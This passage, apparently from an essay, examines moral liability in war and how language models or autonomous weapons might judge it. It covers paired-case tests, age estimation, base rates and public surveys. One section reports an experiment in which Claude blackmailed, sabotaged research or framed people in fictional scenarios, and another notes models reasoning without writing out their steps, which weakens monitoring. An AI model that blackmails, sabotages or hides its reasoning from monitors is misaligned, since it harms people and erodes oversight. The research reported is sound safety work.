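| All the evidence he could find suggests that his side's war is just | Liable | Not liable | Less liable or not liable, depending on which of McMahan's accounts we follow | Lawful target |
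| His country is defending itself, and the patrol belongs to the invader | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Lawful target |
| He surrenders instead of firing | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not a lawful target |
| He has a different name and speaks a different language | Liable | Liable | Liable | Lawful target |

The pattern of a model's answers would show which theory it was closest to, even if its explanations named another. If only surrender changed its verdict, for example, the model would in effect be applying the law of war.

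A model that may only answer yes or no cannot express "less liable", so the test needs a further question. The researcher could ask how great a risk of injury the patrol should accept to capture the soldier alive. No theory supplies an exact figure, but McMahan and Sutherland both imply that the risk should be higher for the coerced man than for the willing one. The researcher could therefore score the order of the answers without deciding what the numbers should be.

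The score also has to compare relevant changes with irrelevant ones. If adding the drug changes a model's verdict in 30 per cent of cases, and merely rewording the case changes it in 24 per cent, the model has hardly responded to the drug. To measure this, the researcher would ask the model about each version several times, in separate conversations and different styles. Some versions could include a general's opinion, for or against, as in Kim and Flanigan's experiment.

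The cases should also be new. The falling man and the drugged driver are probably in models' training data, along with what McMahan and Thomson say about them, so a model might recall the right answer rather than work it out. The important fact should sometimes be hard to find. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises tests that rely on ready-made scenarios whose moral features are already highlighted. In a three-page patrol report, for example, the only sign of the drug might be that a witness saw the soldier stumble and repeat whatever anyone said to him.

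Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) argue for tests of this general kind in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, adds that such testing should come before anyone relies on a model to allocate organs for transplant. Passing a paired test would be evidence of competence, because a model that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason would usually get the other half of the pair wrong.

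### Teaching verdicts and teaching reasons

An experiment by the AI company Anthropic suggests that if a model failed this test, training it on many similar pairs with the right answers might not work very well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to stop the company's model, Claude, from misbehaving in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older version, misbehaved 22 per cent of the time.

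The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. This only reduced the rate to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI explaining the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The AI made the right choice in both sets of examples, so the difference came from the explanations.

A less similar set of examples worked even better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI itself faced no temptation. This set matched the best results from the earlier approach with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on a broader check for bad behaviour. For each example, Claude had rewritten its first answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

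For liability, this suggests that designers should explain their labels as well as supply them. If they label the drugged soldier "not liable" and the coerced one "less liable", they should add that a threat leaves a person with a choice and the drug does not. A model that had learned this might judge a sleepwalking soldier correctly. This is an extrapolation, because Kutasov and colleagues tested whether a model behaved badly itself, not whether it judged other people correctly. There was also no dispute that blackmail was wrong, but McMahan and Ferzan disagree about the reasons for liability and reach opposite verdicts on the conscientious driver. Designers who wanted to teach those reasons would first have to choose between the two accounts.

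Others at Anthropic are less optimistic about how well such training generalises. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both assessments can be true, because one method can generalise better than another and still fail often. Either way, designers should keep some kinds of excuse out of the training examples and use them only for testing. For example, they could train a model on duress and mistaken belief, then test it on drugs and hypnosis.

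### Stated reasons and real ones

A language model has no list of rules for an investigator to look up, but it can generate an explanation of its verdict in ordinary language, for example that the guard was under threat of death and therefore less responsible. This explanation would be very useful if the threat actually changed the verdict.

A model's explanation often doesn't reveal how it reached its verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the tone and moral vocabulary of models' explanations shifted when the prompt changed, and they suggest treating the explanations as rationalisations of the verdict. Kim and Flanigan examined 500 pieces of written reasoning that ended with the model giving in to misleading pressure. On factual questions, the reasoning reached the right answer in about a third of cases before the model gave the wrong one. On moral questions, the reasoning itself went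 wrong in 82 per cent of cases, so a reader would have found an argument that supported the verdict.

Newer models may make this harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. If these methods became reliable, they could help show whether a verdict about the guard depended on the threat against him or on his nationality.

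Testing pairs of cases that differ in one detail can partly substitute for inspecting how a model reaches its verdicts. If removing the threat from the description changes the verdict but changing the guard's nationality does not, this is better evidence of what the verdict depends on than anything in the model's explanation. Researchers can test a model on thousands of variations in an afternoon, which they could never do with a soldier. But they can test only the variations they think of, whereas a formula with no term for nationality can never respond to it directly.

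The learned model has the advantage when a case is new. If a guard turns out to be sleepwalking, a language model will probably identify this as relevant even though nobody wrote a rule for it, but it may not change its verdict by the right amount.

### Combining principles with learned judgment

Designers can combine the two approaches, for example by giving a language model written principles and letting it apply them. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document of principles it uses in training, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does include. A similar document for liability could say that duress reduces responsibility but rarely removes it, and explain why. Anyone could read and criticise it, but they would still have to test whether the model followed it, because what "rarely" meant in each case would depend on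 the model.

Another option is to have the model supply the inputs to a formula. The model could read witness statements and estimate the cost to the guard of refusing, and it might notice that he could have aimed over the soldiers' heads. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would then turn these estimates into a score. An investigator could see which estimate caused a bad result, but the formula would not make the estimates more consistent. In the earlier example with *N* = 100, the guard scored 0.1 because refusing had a cost of 80 units. If rewording a statement led the model to estimate that cost at 40, the same formula would give 0.3, three times the blame for the same conduct.

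The safest combination for a weapon is probably still a fixed outer limit set by the law of war and a learned model that can only add reasons to hold fire. During development, designers could also run the same cases through the model and a rule-based program and examine every disagreement. Some disagreements would be the model's mistakes, while others would reveal excuses that nobody had written into the rules.

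### Whose judgments the model learns

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. For liability, it matters a lot whose judgments they match. A model that matched most people's would permit killing the falling man, which McMahan thinks is wrong. One trained on the judgments of military lawyers would classify the drugged soldier as a lawful target and might never assess whether killing him wronged him.

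Even the experts behind MoReBench were a narrow group. Of the 53, 44 came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and none came from Africa or the Middle East. About three-quarters were men. A second expert reviewed each list of criteria, which helps catch one person's oddities but not assumptions both experts share. The Reddit forum has its own cultural slant, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude wrote and revised the training answers, following principles the company had chosen.

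An army would probably have its own officers supply the examples. These might include many enemy conscripts who seemed dangerous and few of the army's own soldiers fighting in an unjust war, and a model could learn from this that only the enemy is ever liable. That rule wouldn't be written down, so nobody could find it by reading the rules. One way to detect it would be to test the model on paired cases with the two sides swapped.

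Trainers could also label each case with each theory's verdict instead of a single correct answer. MoReBench includes a smaller set of 150 cases that does something similar, testing how well models reason within a named moral theory. The models scored about 65 per cent on average for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning and about 57 per cent for a theory based on mutually beneficial agreement. None of the five theories tested is about liability to defensive killing, but the same method could cover those of Thomson, Ferzan and McMahan. A model that advises people could then report that the drugged soldier is liable on Thomson's view and not on McMahan's. For a weapon, someone would still have to decide which verdict it should act on.

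## What a machine can know about the person it judges

A language model could pass a test with paired cases and still misjudge most of the people it assessed in a war. Each case in the test includes a statement, or at least a hint, that someone has drugged the soldier or threatened to execute him, but a camera at a checkpoint shows only a young man with a rifle. Certainty about which moral theory is right would not make his reasons for being there any easier to discover.

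A machine may have to judge a person's state of mind before any question of excuse arises. In a 2012 chapter on robotic warfare, Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello argued that telling fighters from civilians in a mixed population requires attributing mental states to them. Where everyone present is a soldier, a machine can rely on uniforms and vehicles. In a town where the fighters dress like everybody else, it has to work out what people believe and intend. A man running towards a patrol may move in much the same way whether he is attacking it, fleeing from someone behind him or chasing his child. The law is little help, because Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant and so gives no features for a machine to look for.

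Wood treats mistaken targeting as a technical problem that progress in facial recognition and biometric analysis could plausibly solve or at least reduce. Facial recognition might show that a man is on a list of known insurgents, but it can't show what he is about to do, let alone why. Even a machine that never confused fighters with civilians could fail to distinguish a willing guard from a coerced one.

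### Which excuses show

The facts that matter to liability differ a good deal in how visible they are:

| Fact | Possible outward signs | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Face, height, voice, identity papers | How mature he is for his age |
| Control | Stumbling, slurred speech | A drug or hypnosis that leaves his movements normal |
| Coercion | An officer holding a gun on him | A threat to his family, or whether he would have fought anyway |
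| Belief | What his government has told everyone | Whether he believed it, and how hard he tried to check |
| Past choices | Enlistment records | Whether he had a real chance to refuse |

The hardest of these to establish is probably whether he would have fought even if nobody had threatened him, which he may not know himself.

Some facts that are hidden at the scene can be found elsewhere. A system that advises a commander might have days to compare letters, witness statements and army records, so it could uncover facts about the guard that an autonomous weapon could not detect in the few seconds it observes him.

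### Estimating age

Age is the easiest of these facts to study, because a tester can compare the machine's estimate with a birth certificate. To measure the error rate for coercion, a tester would need fighters whose real reasons for fighting were already known, and those whose reasons were easiest to confirm might not be typical.

In 2014 NIST, the US standards institute, reported on tests of age-estimation software that used a database of six million images. The best program was wrong by 4.3 years on average, and came within five years of the person's age 67 per cent of the time. Software has improved a lot since then, and one supplier, Yoti, now reports an average error of 1.3 years for people aged 13 to 17, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. An average error of one or two years could still let a 12-year-old pass for 14 or a 16-year-old for 18, according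 to a 2026 government study quoted by POST.

Averages can hide large differences between groups. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, plans to use age-estimation software from 2027 on asylum seekers who say they are children. Human Rights Watch objects in *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) that the technology did worse on some groups, notably Africans, in the Home Office's own tests. Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* gives the average error for girls from sub-Saharan Africa as 4.6 years.

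The quality of the photograph matters too. EIN, a British immigration-law website, reports that software from the Home Office's supplier, Cognitec, mistook more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds for adults when tested on photographs from the US border. Immigration officers take the border pictures in NIST's tests with a webcam, often at an angle or in bad light, according to NIST's *innovatrics 003*. The Home Office mostly tested high-quality images of people with documents, so its results may overstate the software's accuracy, according to WIRED's *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks*. The software would presumably have even more trouble judging the age of a soldier who is wearing a helmet and does not want to be photographed.

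An error of a year or two matters less for liability than for an asylum claim, because on McMahan's view turning 18 makes little moral difference. Mistaking a 12-year-old boy for a 17-year-old would be much worse, and where the average error is 4.6 years, mistakes of that size must be fairly common. Even a perfect estimate of his age would not show how well this particular boy could resist an order.

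### An imaginary test for coercion

Suppose somebody invents a test for coercion, and a machine applies it to 1,000 armed people. Of these, 200 are fighting only because someone has threatened them, and the other 800 are willing. The test detects 80 per cent of the coerced people and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the willing ones. It therefore flags 160 coerced people and 80 willing ones, so two-thirds of the people it flags are coerced. It misses the other 40 coerced people.

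Now suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 are coerced. The same test flags 40 of them, along with 95 willing fighters, so only 30 per cent of the people it flags are coerced. The test is as accurate as before, but there are more willing people for it to be wrong about. Statisticians call the share of coerced people in the whole group the *base rate*, and the meaning of a flag depends heavily on it:

| Coerced people among the 1,000 | People flagged | Share of flagged people who are coerced | Coerced people missed | Share of unflagged people who are coerced |
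|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 135 | 30% | 10 | 1% |
| 200 | 240 | 67% | 40 | 5% |
| 800 | 660 | 97% | 160 | 47% |

If the machine uses the test as a reason to hold fire, the last column matters most, because the machine is readier to attack people the test doesn't flag. In an army that fights mostly under threat, nearly half of those people are coerced, so an officer could not safely read "not flagged" as "willing".

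Anyone using the test needs to know the base rate of threats, and it isn't obvious where to get it. Deserters could say how common threats were in their units, but they probably aren't representative of the men who stay. Prisoners have an obvious reason to claim that somebody forced them.

On McMahan's view, coercion seldom removes liability altogether, so a flag would usually be only a reason to accept more risk for the flagged person's sake.

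All these figures hold only if nobody is trying to fool the test. If the other side holds its fire against people who look coerced, willing fighters have a reason to look coerced. Similarly, adult migrants sometimes claim to be children to avoid removal, according to the Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026).

Suppose that in the earlier group of 200 coerced people and 800 willing fighters, half of the willing fighters imitate the signs of coercion well enough for the test to flag 80 per cent of them. The test now flags 320 impostors, 40 of the other willing fighters and 160 coerced people, so the share of flagged people who are coerced falls from 67 per cent to 31. If all 800 imitate the signs equally well, the share falls to 20 per cent, which makes the test useless because that is the base rate.

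Designers could demand stronger signs of coercion, but the test would then miss more people who are coerced but don't show it. Signs that are hard to fake, such as a 12-year-old's face, would be more reliable. Faking an excuse also harms people who have a real one, because opponents who have been fooled a few times may stop believing anybody. For much the same reason, the law of war forbids soldiers to pretend to surrender in order to attack.

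### Deciding without the facts

When a machine lacks information about an individual, it can rely on what is true of most people in his group. In McMahan's imagined case, soldiers know nothing about an enemy but shoot at him because around 95 per cent of his army is liable. How well this works depends on the fact in question. A government tells all its soldiers much the same story about the war, so that story is decent evidence of what any one of them believes. Group membership is weaker evidence of the threat a soldier poses, which varies more between units and between individuals.

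The conscript at the checkpoint also belongs to many groups, including his army, its conscripts, the 17-year-olds among them and the men at that post, and the proportion who are liable may differ between these groups. A narrower group will usually describe him better, but there will be less evidence about it. A careless or cynical designer could choose "men of fighting age in this district", and the machine might then attack someone because of what his neighbours had done. The proportion of a group who are liable can make it reasonable to believe that a member is liable without making him so.

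Another approach is to adopt a presumption, a rule for what to assume when the evidence is poor. Under British asylum policy, as Jha (2026) explains in *Classified Before Heard*, officials must treat someone who claims to be a child as a child unless two officers independently decide that his appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" that he is "significantly over 18". Shops apply a similar rule when they ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove that they are 18. NIST also tests age-estimation software under this rule, and in May 2026 the lowest false positive rate was about 1.7 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Putting the threshold several years above the legal age makes it rare for a child to pass as an adult, but it also means that many people in their early twenties have to prove their age.

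The equivalent rule for a weapon would be to presume that a person is not liable unless the evidence strongly suggests that he is. But here caution can cause worse harm than inconvenience. Suppose a gunman is about to kill a member of a patrol that is defending its country, and the machine guarding her estimates a 90 per cent chance that he is liable. If it shoots him, there is a one-in-ten chance that it kills someone who is not liable, but if it holds fire, she will almost certainly die, and she is not liable. A presumption strong enough to protect him would be unfair to her. If he were aiming at an empty vehicle instead, the same presumption would lead only to the loss of equipment. The strength of the presumption should therefore depend on who would be harmed if the machine held fire.

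People can also challenge a wrong decision under the asylum rule, which someone a machine has already killed cannot do. When the UK Supreme Court upheld the policy in 2021, it reasoned that people should deal with individual errors through such challenges.

Using less force avoids part of this problem. If machines rarely need to kill, as Wood argues, they can often capture someone instead, and somebody can then question the prisoner about who threatened him and check his answer. Capture also works fairly well against pretence, because a willing fighter who falsely claims he was coerced survives but is out of the war. It does not help against someone who is already pulling the trigger.

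Finally, a machine can refer uncertain cases to a human. This helps if the human has information the machine lacks, for instance because he has questioned deserters from the guard's unit or understands what the guard is shouting. If he is looking at the same picture on a screen, he may only be guessing too. Human Rights Watch stated in a report on killer robots that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter takes an understanding of intentions that no robot could have. A reply on the blog Duck of Minerva raises the question of how much soldiers typically understand.

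People can get hard cases about age badly wrong even with the person standing in front of them. Jha describes an official inspection of 100 initial decisions by the Home Office. In 29 of them, officials had treated the person as an adult and a local authority later decided the case. Of those 29 people, 22 turned out to be children. These cases had gone on to a further assessment, so we can't infer from them how often officials are wrong overall.

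Jha objects mainly to how early in the process officials will use the age software. The Home Office describes it as merely assistive, but it will inform the first decision about a young person, before a social worker or (usually) a lawyer is involved, and that decision determines how the system treats him afterwards. A weapon that refers decisions to an officer could have the same problem. If the officer has ten seconds and no information beyond the machine's judgment that the guard is probably willing, he will most likely accept it.

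### How much risk is fair

A machine will sometimes kill people who are not liable, whichever of these policies it follows. Simpson and Müller (2015) ask in *Just War and Robots' Killings* how often a weapon can permissibly do this.

Simpson and Müller begin with ordinary engineering. Nobody can build a bridge that will survive every possible flood, so a bridge has to meet a standard of reliability, which they call its *tolerance level*. If the bridge collapses in a flood more severe than the standard covers, such as one expected once in 300 years, the deaths may be nobody's fault. With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether they meet the standard. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000, we have to look at its record across many patients. The same is true of a weapon that selects its own targets.

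But patients take the drug for their own benefit, while the civilians of country A never agreed to let country B's robots endanger them. B also seems to protect its own soldiers by moving the risk onto those civilians. Simpson and Müller reply that we should compare the risk from the robots with the risk the same civilians would face from an all-human army. Similarly, villagers who live below a dam that might burst have no complaint if they are less likely to drown than they were without it.

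They conclude that the weapon must pose less risk to people who are not liable than human soldiers would, and that this risk must be as low as technically feasible. If the weapon meets both conditions, there may be nobody to blame for some of its killings of people who are not liable, because those killings infringe the victims' rights without violating them.

A fall in the total number of deaths is not enough, as an example partly taken from the philosopher James Lenman shows. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so we should expect 40 deaths. The possible policies are:

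| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, and 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, and 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it does so by making a million people five times as likely to die. This violates Lenman's principle that anyone who imposes a risk must aim their precautions at the safety of each person affected. Under G everybody is safer than before, though some gain more than others. H would be fairer, but if it isn't available, nobody has good reason to reject G. Simpson and Müller think robots can be like G, because the soldiers the robots replace face no risk and the other side's civilians face less than they did.

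The figures on age estimation suggest how a weapon could turn out like F instead. Suppose a machine is better than soldiers at recognising children overall, but worse at recognising girls from one region. Using it would lower the average risk but raise the risk to those girls. A designer who took Lenman's principle seriously would have to compare the machine with human soldiers group by group.

The comparison is also strange for an invader to rely on. A robot that killed fewer of a country's defenders than human soldiers do would only reduce a wrong that the invader could avoid by not invading. Simpson and Müller can accept this, since they offer their conditions as necessary but not sufficient for using such weapons justly.

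They take no side on who is liable, and use the usual distinction between combatants and civilians for simplicity. If McMahan's criterion replaces that distinction, drugged fighters are among the people the weapon must not endanger. Human soldiers mostly can't recognise these fighters and shoot them along with everyone else, so a machine could do better than human soldiers while sparing hardly any of them. The requirement to make the risk as low as feasible then matters much more. Under it, an army might have to use a test for drugged fighters that was no better than the imaginary test for coercion, because missing one in five of them is better than missing them all.

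Simpson and Müller think robots would most obviously meet their conditions underwater, in space, in combat between aircraft, and on nearly uninhabited land, where there are few civilians to hit by mistake. These settings are much less reassuring under McMahan's criterion, because a submarine far from any civilian may still have conscripts on board whose officers would shoot them for refusing to serve, and a machine outside the hull cannot detect this.

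## How deep the moral disagreement runs

Suppose a machine that could sink a submarine had complete information about each sailor on board, including who had volunteered and who believed in the war. Philosophers with the same information would still disagree about which sailors the attack would wrong. They might disagree about what makes a person liable, whether the morality of individual self-defence applies to war at all, or how to settle such questions. In real wars they also disagree about the facts, because nobody has such complete information.

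### From facts to method

Some disputes that sound moral are largely about what soldiers are like. Lang has argued that conscientiousness helps to excuse soldiers on the unjust side who would not be fighting unless they believed their cause was just. McMahan suspects that such soldiers are quite rare, and thinks a soldier can do a lot to find out whether his war is just. Evidence about soldiers could change either philosopher's mind.

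Other disputes remain even when the facts are agreed. One concerns a soldier on the unjust side who, unknown to his opponents, will never fire his weapon. In his 2011 reply to critics, McMahan argues that this soldier is responsible for appearing to be a threat, which may mean he has no grounds for complaint if they shoot him. He compares the soldier to a practical joker who pretends so convincingly to be a murderer that his victim, who happens to be armed, is about to shoot him. McMahan thinks a third party who knows about the joke may not kill the victim to save the joker. In his survey *Just War Theory*, Lazar objects that many soldiers, unlike the joker, are not at fault. If a blameless appearance of danger were enough for liability, soldiers in a just war would be liable too, since their opponents often have reason to think them dangerous and in the wrong. That would bring back the moral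 equality between combatants that McMahan rejects.

A more radical disagreement is over whether to judge soldiers individually. The philosopher Noam Zohar, whom Barry and Christie discuss, sees war as a confrontation between nations as well as individuals. He accepts that many enemy soldiers are morally innocent, and that the morality of individual self-defence would not permit killing them. But he thinks their opponents may kill them anyway, because they are agents of an aggressor nation. On this view a soldier's excuses hardly matter. Barry and Christie object with the case of Werner Heisenberg, the physicist who worked on Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War. Some observers claim he deliberately slowed the work. If he did, it is hard to believe he was as liable as a colleague who wanted Hitler to have the bomb, yet both were part of the war effort. Lazar considers the dispute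 about individuals and collectives potentially the most consequential of those between revisionists and traditionalists, and the hardest to settle.

Philosophers also disagree about what to do when a theory conflicts with a firm intuition. Most just war theorists use a method that John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. They revise their principles to fit their considered judgments about cases, and their judgments to fit their principles, until the two cohere. But the method doesn't settle which to revise when they conflict. Lazar is surer that British and American voters were not liable to be killed over the 2003 invasion of Iraq than he could be of any theory of liability or any hypothetical case. McMahan instead gives up his belief that you may kill a falling man to save yourself, because he cannot reconcile it with his other judgments.

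These disagreements affect a designer in different ways. Better intelligence would help resolve the factual ones. A dispute about what grounds liability might change one term in a formula. If Zohar is right, most of the formula is unnecessary, because the machine needs to know only which army a person belongs to and which side is the aggressor. Two designers who agreed on everything except method might test the finished system differently. If it classified an ordinary taxpayer as liable, a designer who thought like Lazar would call that a bug, while the other would first check whether the reasoning was sound.

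### Where the verdicts agree

The table compares the three criteria of liability with the orthodox view in cases where each person will kill someone unless somebody kills him first.

| Case | Thomson | Culpability | McMahan | Orthodox view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpable attacker | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable if he is a soldier |
| Mistaken resident | Liable | Not liable | Liable | No verdict outside war |
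| Conscientious driver | Liable | Not liable | Liable | No verdict outside war |
| Nonresponsible threat | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable if he is a soldier |
| Child soldier in an unjust war | Liable | Less liable, or not liable if he is blameless | Usually less liable, but not liable if he could not resist his orders | Liable |
| Soldier in a just war who attacks only enemy soldiers | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

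All four columns agree in only one of the six cases, that of a culpable attacker who is also a soldier. Even this agreement is partly a matter of wording. As Barry and Christie point out, Walzer's soldiers lose their immunity from attack but keep the right to defend themselves, while his critics think that people may not fight back against harm to which they are liable. The three criteria also agree about the soldier in a just war, but the orthodox view contradicts them. In the other four cases, the criteria disagree with one another.

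Based on the overlap, a specification could safely treat people who are culpable for an unjust threat as liable, provided that killing them is necessary and proportionate. But culpability is among the hardest facts for a machine to establish. The agreement about soldiers in a just war is useful only if someone has truthfully told the machine which side is just.

A more useful point of agreement is that no column treats an excuse as making anyone *more* liable. A designer who doesn't know how much weight to give duress can therefore still require that adding a threat of execution to a case never makes the machine more likely to kill.

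The table counts types of case, so it cannot show how often the theories would disagree in a real war. Disagreement would be rare if most soldiers on the unjust side were willing and well informed, but common if Lazar is right that many of them bear only slight responsibility.

Disagreement about liability also doesn't always lead to disagreement about what to do. McMahan and Bazargan disagree about how liable the conscientious driver is, but both would let the pedestrian kill him.

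### Blameless soldiers on both sides

Barry and Christie think the culpability criterion is nearly right. Their main example comes from a 1962 New York case. A man called Young saw two middle-aged men beating and struggling with a youth. He reasonably believed they were assaulting the boy and went to his rescue, but they were plain-clothes detectives trying to make an arrest. One of them broke a leg in the struggle.

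On McMahan's criterion, Young seems to be liable to defensive harm, because he knowingly used force against people who were not liable to it. Barry and Christie find this hard to accept. Young did what his evidence suggested morality required, or even more, and the legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt says he deserves praise. Someone who knew all the facts could perhaps hurt Young a little to protect the detectives, but it isn't clear that they could hurt him more than they could hurt either detective.

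Some soldiers may be in Young's position. Barry and Christie suggest an indoctrinated North Korean who reasonably believes his country is defending itself, and a young Taliban fighter who lost his family to a drone strike as a child and went to a school run by fanatics. If such people are not liable, a soldier on the unjust side can be the moral equal of a soldier on the just side. This equality is much more limited than Walzer's. It means neither soldier is liable to be killed, but it doesn't give either a licence to kill. It also makes a just war harder to fight, because intentionally killing soldiers who are not liable would be "a grievous wrong".

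Barry and Christie think duress is different because a person who gives in to a threat knows that he is acting wrongly. He may be blameworthy even if we are in no position to blame him, since we would probably have done the same. So they require some culpability for liability but make an exception for people under duress. This would reverse the importance of the excuses available to the conscript at the checkpoint, because the threat of execution would not protect him from liability but a sufficiently convincing lie about the war might.

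They also suggest a narrower position, that someone whose evidence makes an act a duty, or admirable, may not be liable for it, while someone whose evidence merely makes it permissible is. Young would then escape liability and the careful driver would not, since the driver had no duty to go for that drive. A machine would have to assess whether a soldier had good reason to think he *ought* to fight, which takes more evidence than showing he thought he was allowed to.

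Quong's example of the Duped Soldiers is the best challenge to this position. A totalitarian regime uses completely persuasive lies to convince young soldiers that their neighbours are evil aggressors. It then orders them to shell a supposed terrorist camp that is really a village of innocent civilians. A neutral peacekeeping force can save the village only by killing the soldiers. Quong argues that if the soldiers were no more liable than the villagers, the peacekeepers would have no ground for attacking them.

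Barry and Christie reply that the peacekeepers could still intervene if they would kill fewer people than they saved. They have two answers to anyone who thinks the peacekeepers may kill *more* soldiers than there are villagers. First, soldiers should realise that destroying a whole village is disproportionate, whatever they believe about the war, so these soldiers are not blameless. Second, most people think it is worse to kill defenceless civilians than soldiers, even if all of them are innocent.

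A fairer test would have soldiers on both sides. Suppose ten thoroughly deceived soldiers are about to kill five who are defending their country, and peacekeepers can save the five only by killing the ten. Barry and Christie's position implies that the peacekeepers should probably not do so. Many people would still favour saving the five, which supports McMahan's view. But McMahan himself distrusts our intuitions about innocent attackers, so it would be awkward for him to rely on this one.

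### Equality and just institutions

*The Moral Status of Combatants* by Skerker gives a fuller defence of equality, arguing that soldiers on both sides have the same right to fight. Skerker thinks revisionists overlook a moral difference between collective military violence and a collection of individually unjustified violent acts. The theory rests on everyone's duty to support just institutions, and this duty also underlies the contract between combatants.

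The case for this view is strongest where an institution works well and its members cannot each recheck its decisions. A prison officer may lock up a man whom a fair court has convicted, even if the man is innocent, and we would not want every officer to retry every prisoner. A decent state could hardly defend itself if its soldiers obeyed only after deciding for themselves whether each war was just. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Barry and Christie discuss, argues that when a state has proper procedures for deciding whether a war is just, a soldier would be wrong to substitute his private judgment.

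Barry and Christie doubt that the way states decide to go to war is reliable enough to support this argument. They add that if a soldier knows an order is gravely wrong, the procedure behind it cannot make it right to obey. The prison example also has a weakness, since the prisoner is subject to the court that convicted him, while the people an invading army kills are not subject to the invader's government. Any such defence of equality has to explain how a group can authorise its members to harm outsiders who have done nothing to deserve or invite it.

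If Skerker could answer that objection, a machine would not need information about why a particular soldier was fighting. But somebody might still have to specify whether each state's institutions were just enough for the argument to apply, and governments would be no more impartial about that than about the justice of their wars.

### What the public thinks

Walzer's theory is partly an interpretation of moral judgments about war that he thinks people already share, so it matters whether they do share them. Sagan and Valentino (2019), in *Just War and Unjust Soldiers*, asked a representative sample of 750 American adults. Each person read one of five invented news stories about a war between two countries, Eastland and Westria:

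- Eastland invades without provocation, seizes Westria's two largest oil fields and kills 500 soldiers in an assault on a military base.
- Westria has invaded first, and Eastland makes an identical assault as part of its counterattack.
- Eastland is again the aggressor, but its soldiers are unwilling conscripts who don't believe in the war.
- The last two stories repeat the unjust and the just war, and add that Eastland's soldiers massacred unarmed civilians, mostly the wives and children of Westrian soldiers, after taking the base.

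According to Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers* (2019), 62.8 per cent of respondents said that the soldiers who attacked the base acted ethically when their war was just, but only 22 per cent said so when it was unjust. 56.9 per cent favoured imprisoning the soldiers simply for taking part in the unjust war, and 40.6 per cent favoured executing them. Support for execution fell to 21.8 per cent when the soldiers were unwilling conscripts.

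If the groups were equal in size, each had about 150 people. The margin of error was 4 percentage points for the whole sample, so it would be roughly 9 for one group. The main differences are much larger than that.

These answers conflict with moral equality, but they don't match revisionism either. McMahan thinks soldiers should not be punished merely for killing their opponents in an unjust war. No revisionist would excuse a massacre because the cause was just, yet 43 per cent of people who read about a massacre in the just war wanted no punishment, compared with 18.5 per cent in the unjust war. Sagan and Valentino conclude that writing revisionist principles into the law of war would reinforce dangerous intuitions.

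In his reply, *On Reciprocity and Practical Morality* (2019), Walzer suggests that different questions might produce different answers. If researchers asked people how they would want an enemy to treat their own side's prisoners, for example, the answers would probably support moral equality. The political scientist Robert Keohane, in *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019), wanted the survey replicated before anyone drew broad conclusions from it.

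In a separate series of nine studies, Watkins and Goodwin (2019) consistently found that people judged soldiers' actions partly by the justice of their cause, which agrees with the survey (*A fundamental asymmetry in judgments of soldiers at war*). The researchers describe the work in Just Security's *Do Moral Judgments of War Support the Principle of Combatant Equality?* When they explained the principle of combatant equality to Americans recruited online, more than half endorsed it, but people did not apply it. They judged a soldier who shot an enemy running away from a firefight much less harshly if the soldier was on the just side.

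The gap disappeared for some extreme acts, such as defiling corpses or dying to save one's comrades, though a seven-point scale may be too coarse to show small differences at its ends. Whether a soldier was obeying an order made no difference to people's judgments. The gap shrank when people learned that the soldiers on both sides had concluded the war was wrong, had protested against it, and were fighting only because their countries had conscripted them.

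This result is odd for theories of excuse, in which a soldier who thinks his war is just has an excuse that a soldier who knows better lacks. Barry and Christie give that excuse more weight than duress. The public seems to care more about whether a soldier identifies with his cause. In the survey too, people were more lenient towards conscripts who did not believe in the war, but the survey's story changed both conscription and belief at once, so it can't show which mattered. A model that learned from such judgments might judge a cynical conscript less harshly than one whose government had completely deceived him.

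On other questions the public's views seem more traditional. *The principle of discrimination* describes two studies, with 300 and 229 American online workers, in which people considered killing soldiers more permissible than killing civilians. This did not appear to change when one side's cause was clearly just. In *The influence of war on moral judgments about harm*, Watkins and Laham (2019) ran three studies with 263, 557 and 793 people, who found it more acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five in war than in peace, especially if the one person belonged to an outgroup. People therefore seem to agree with Walzer, against many revisionists, that war is morally special.

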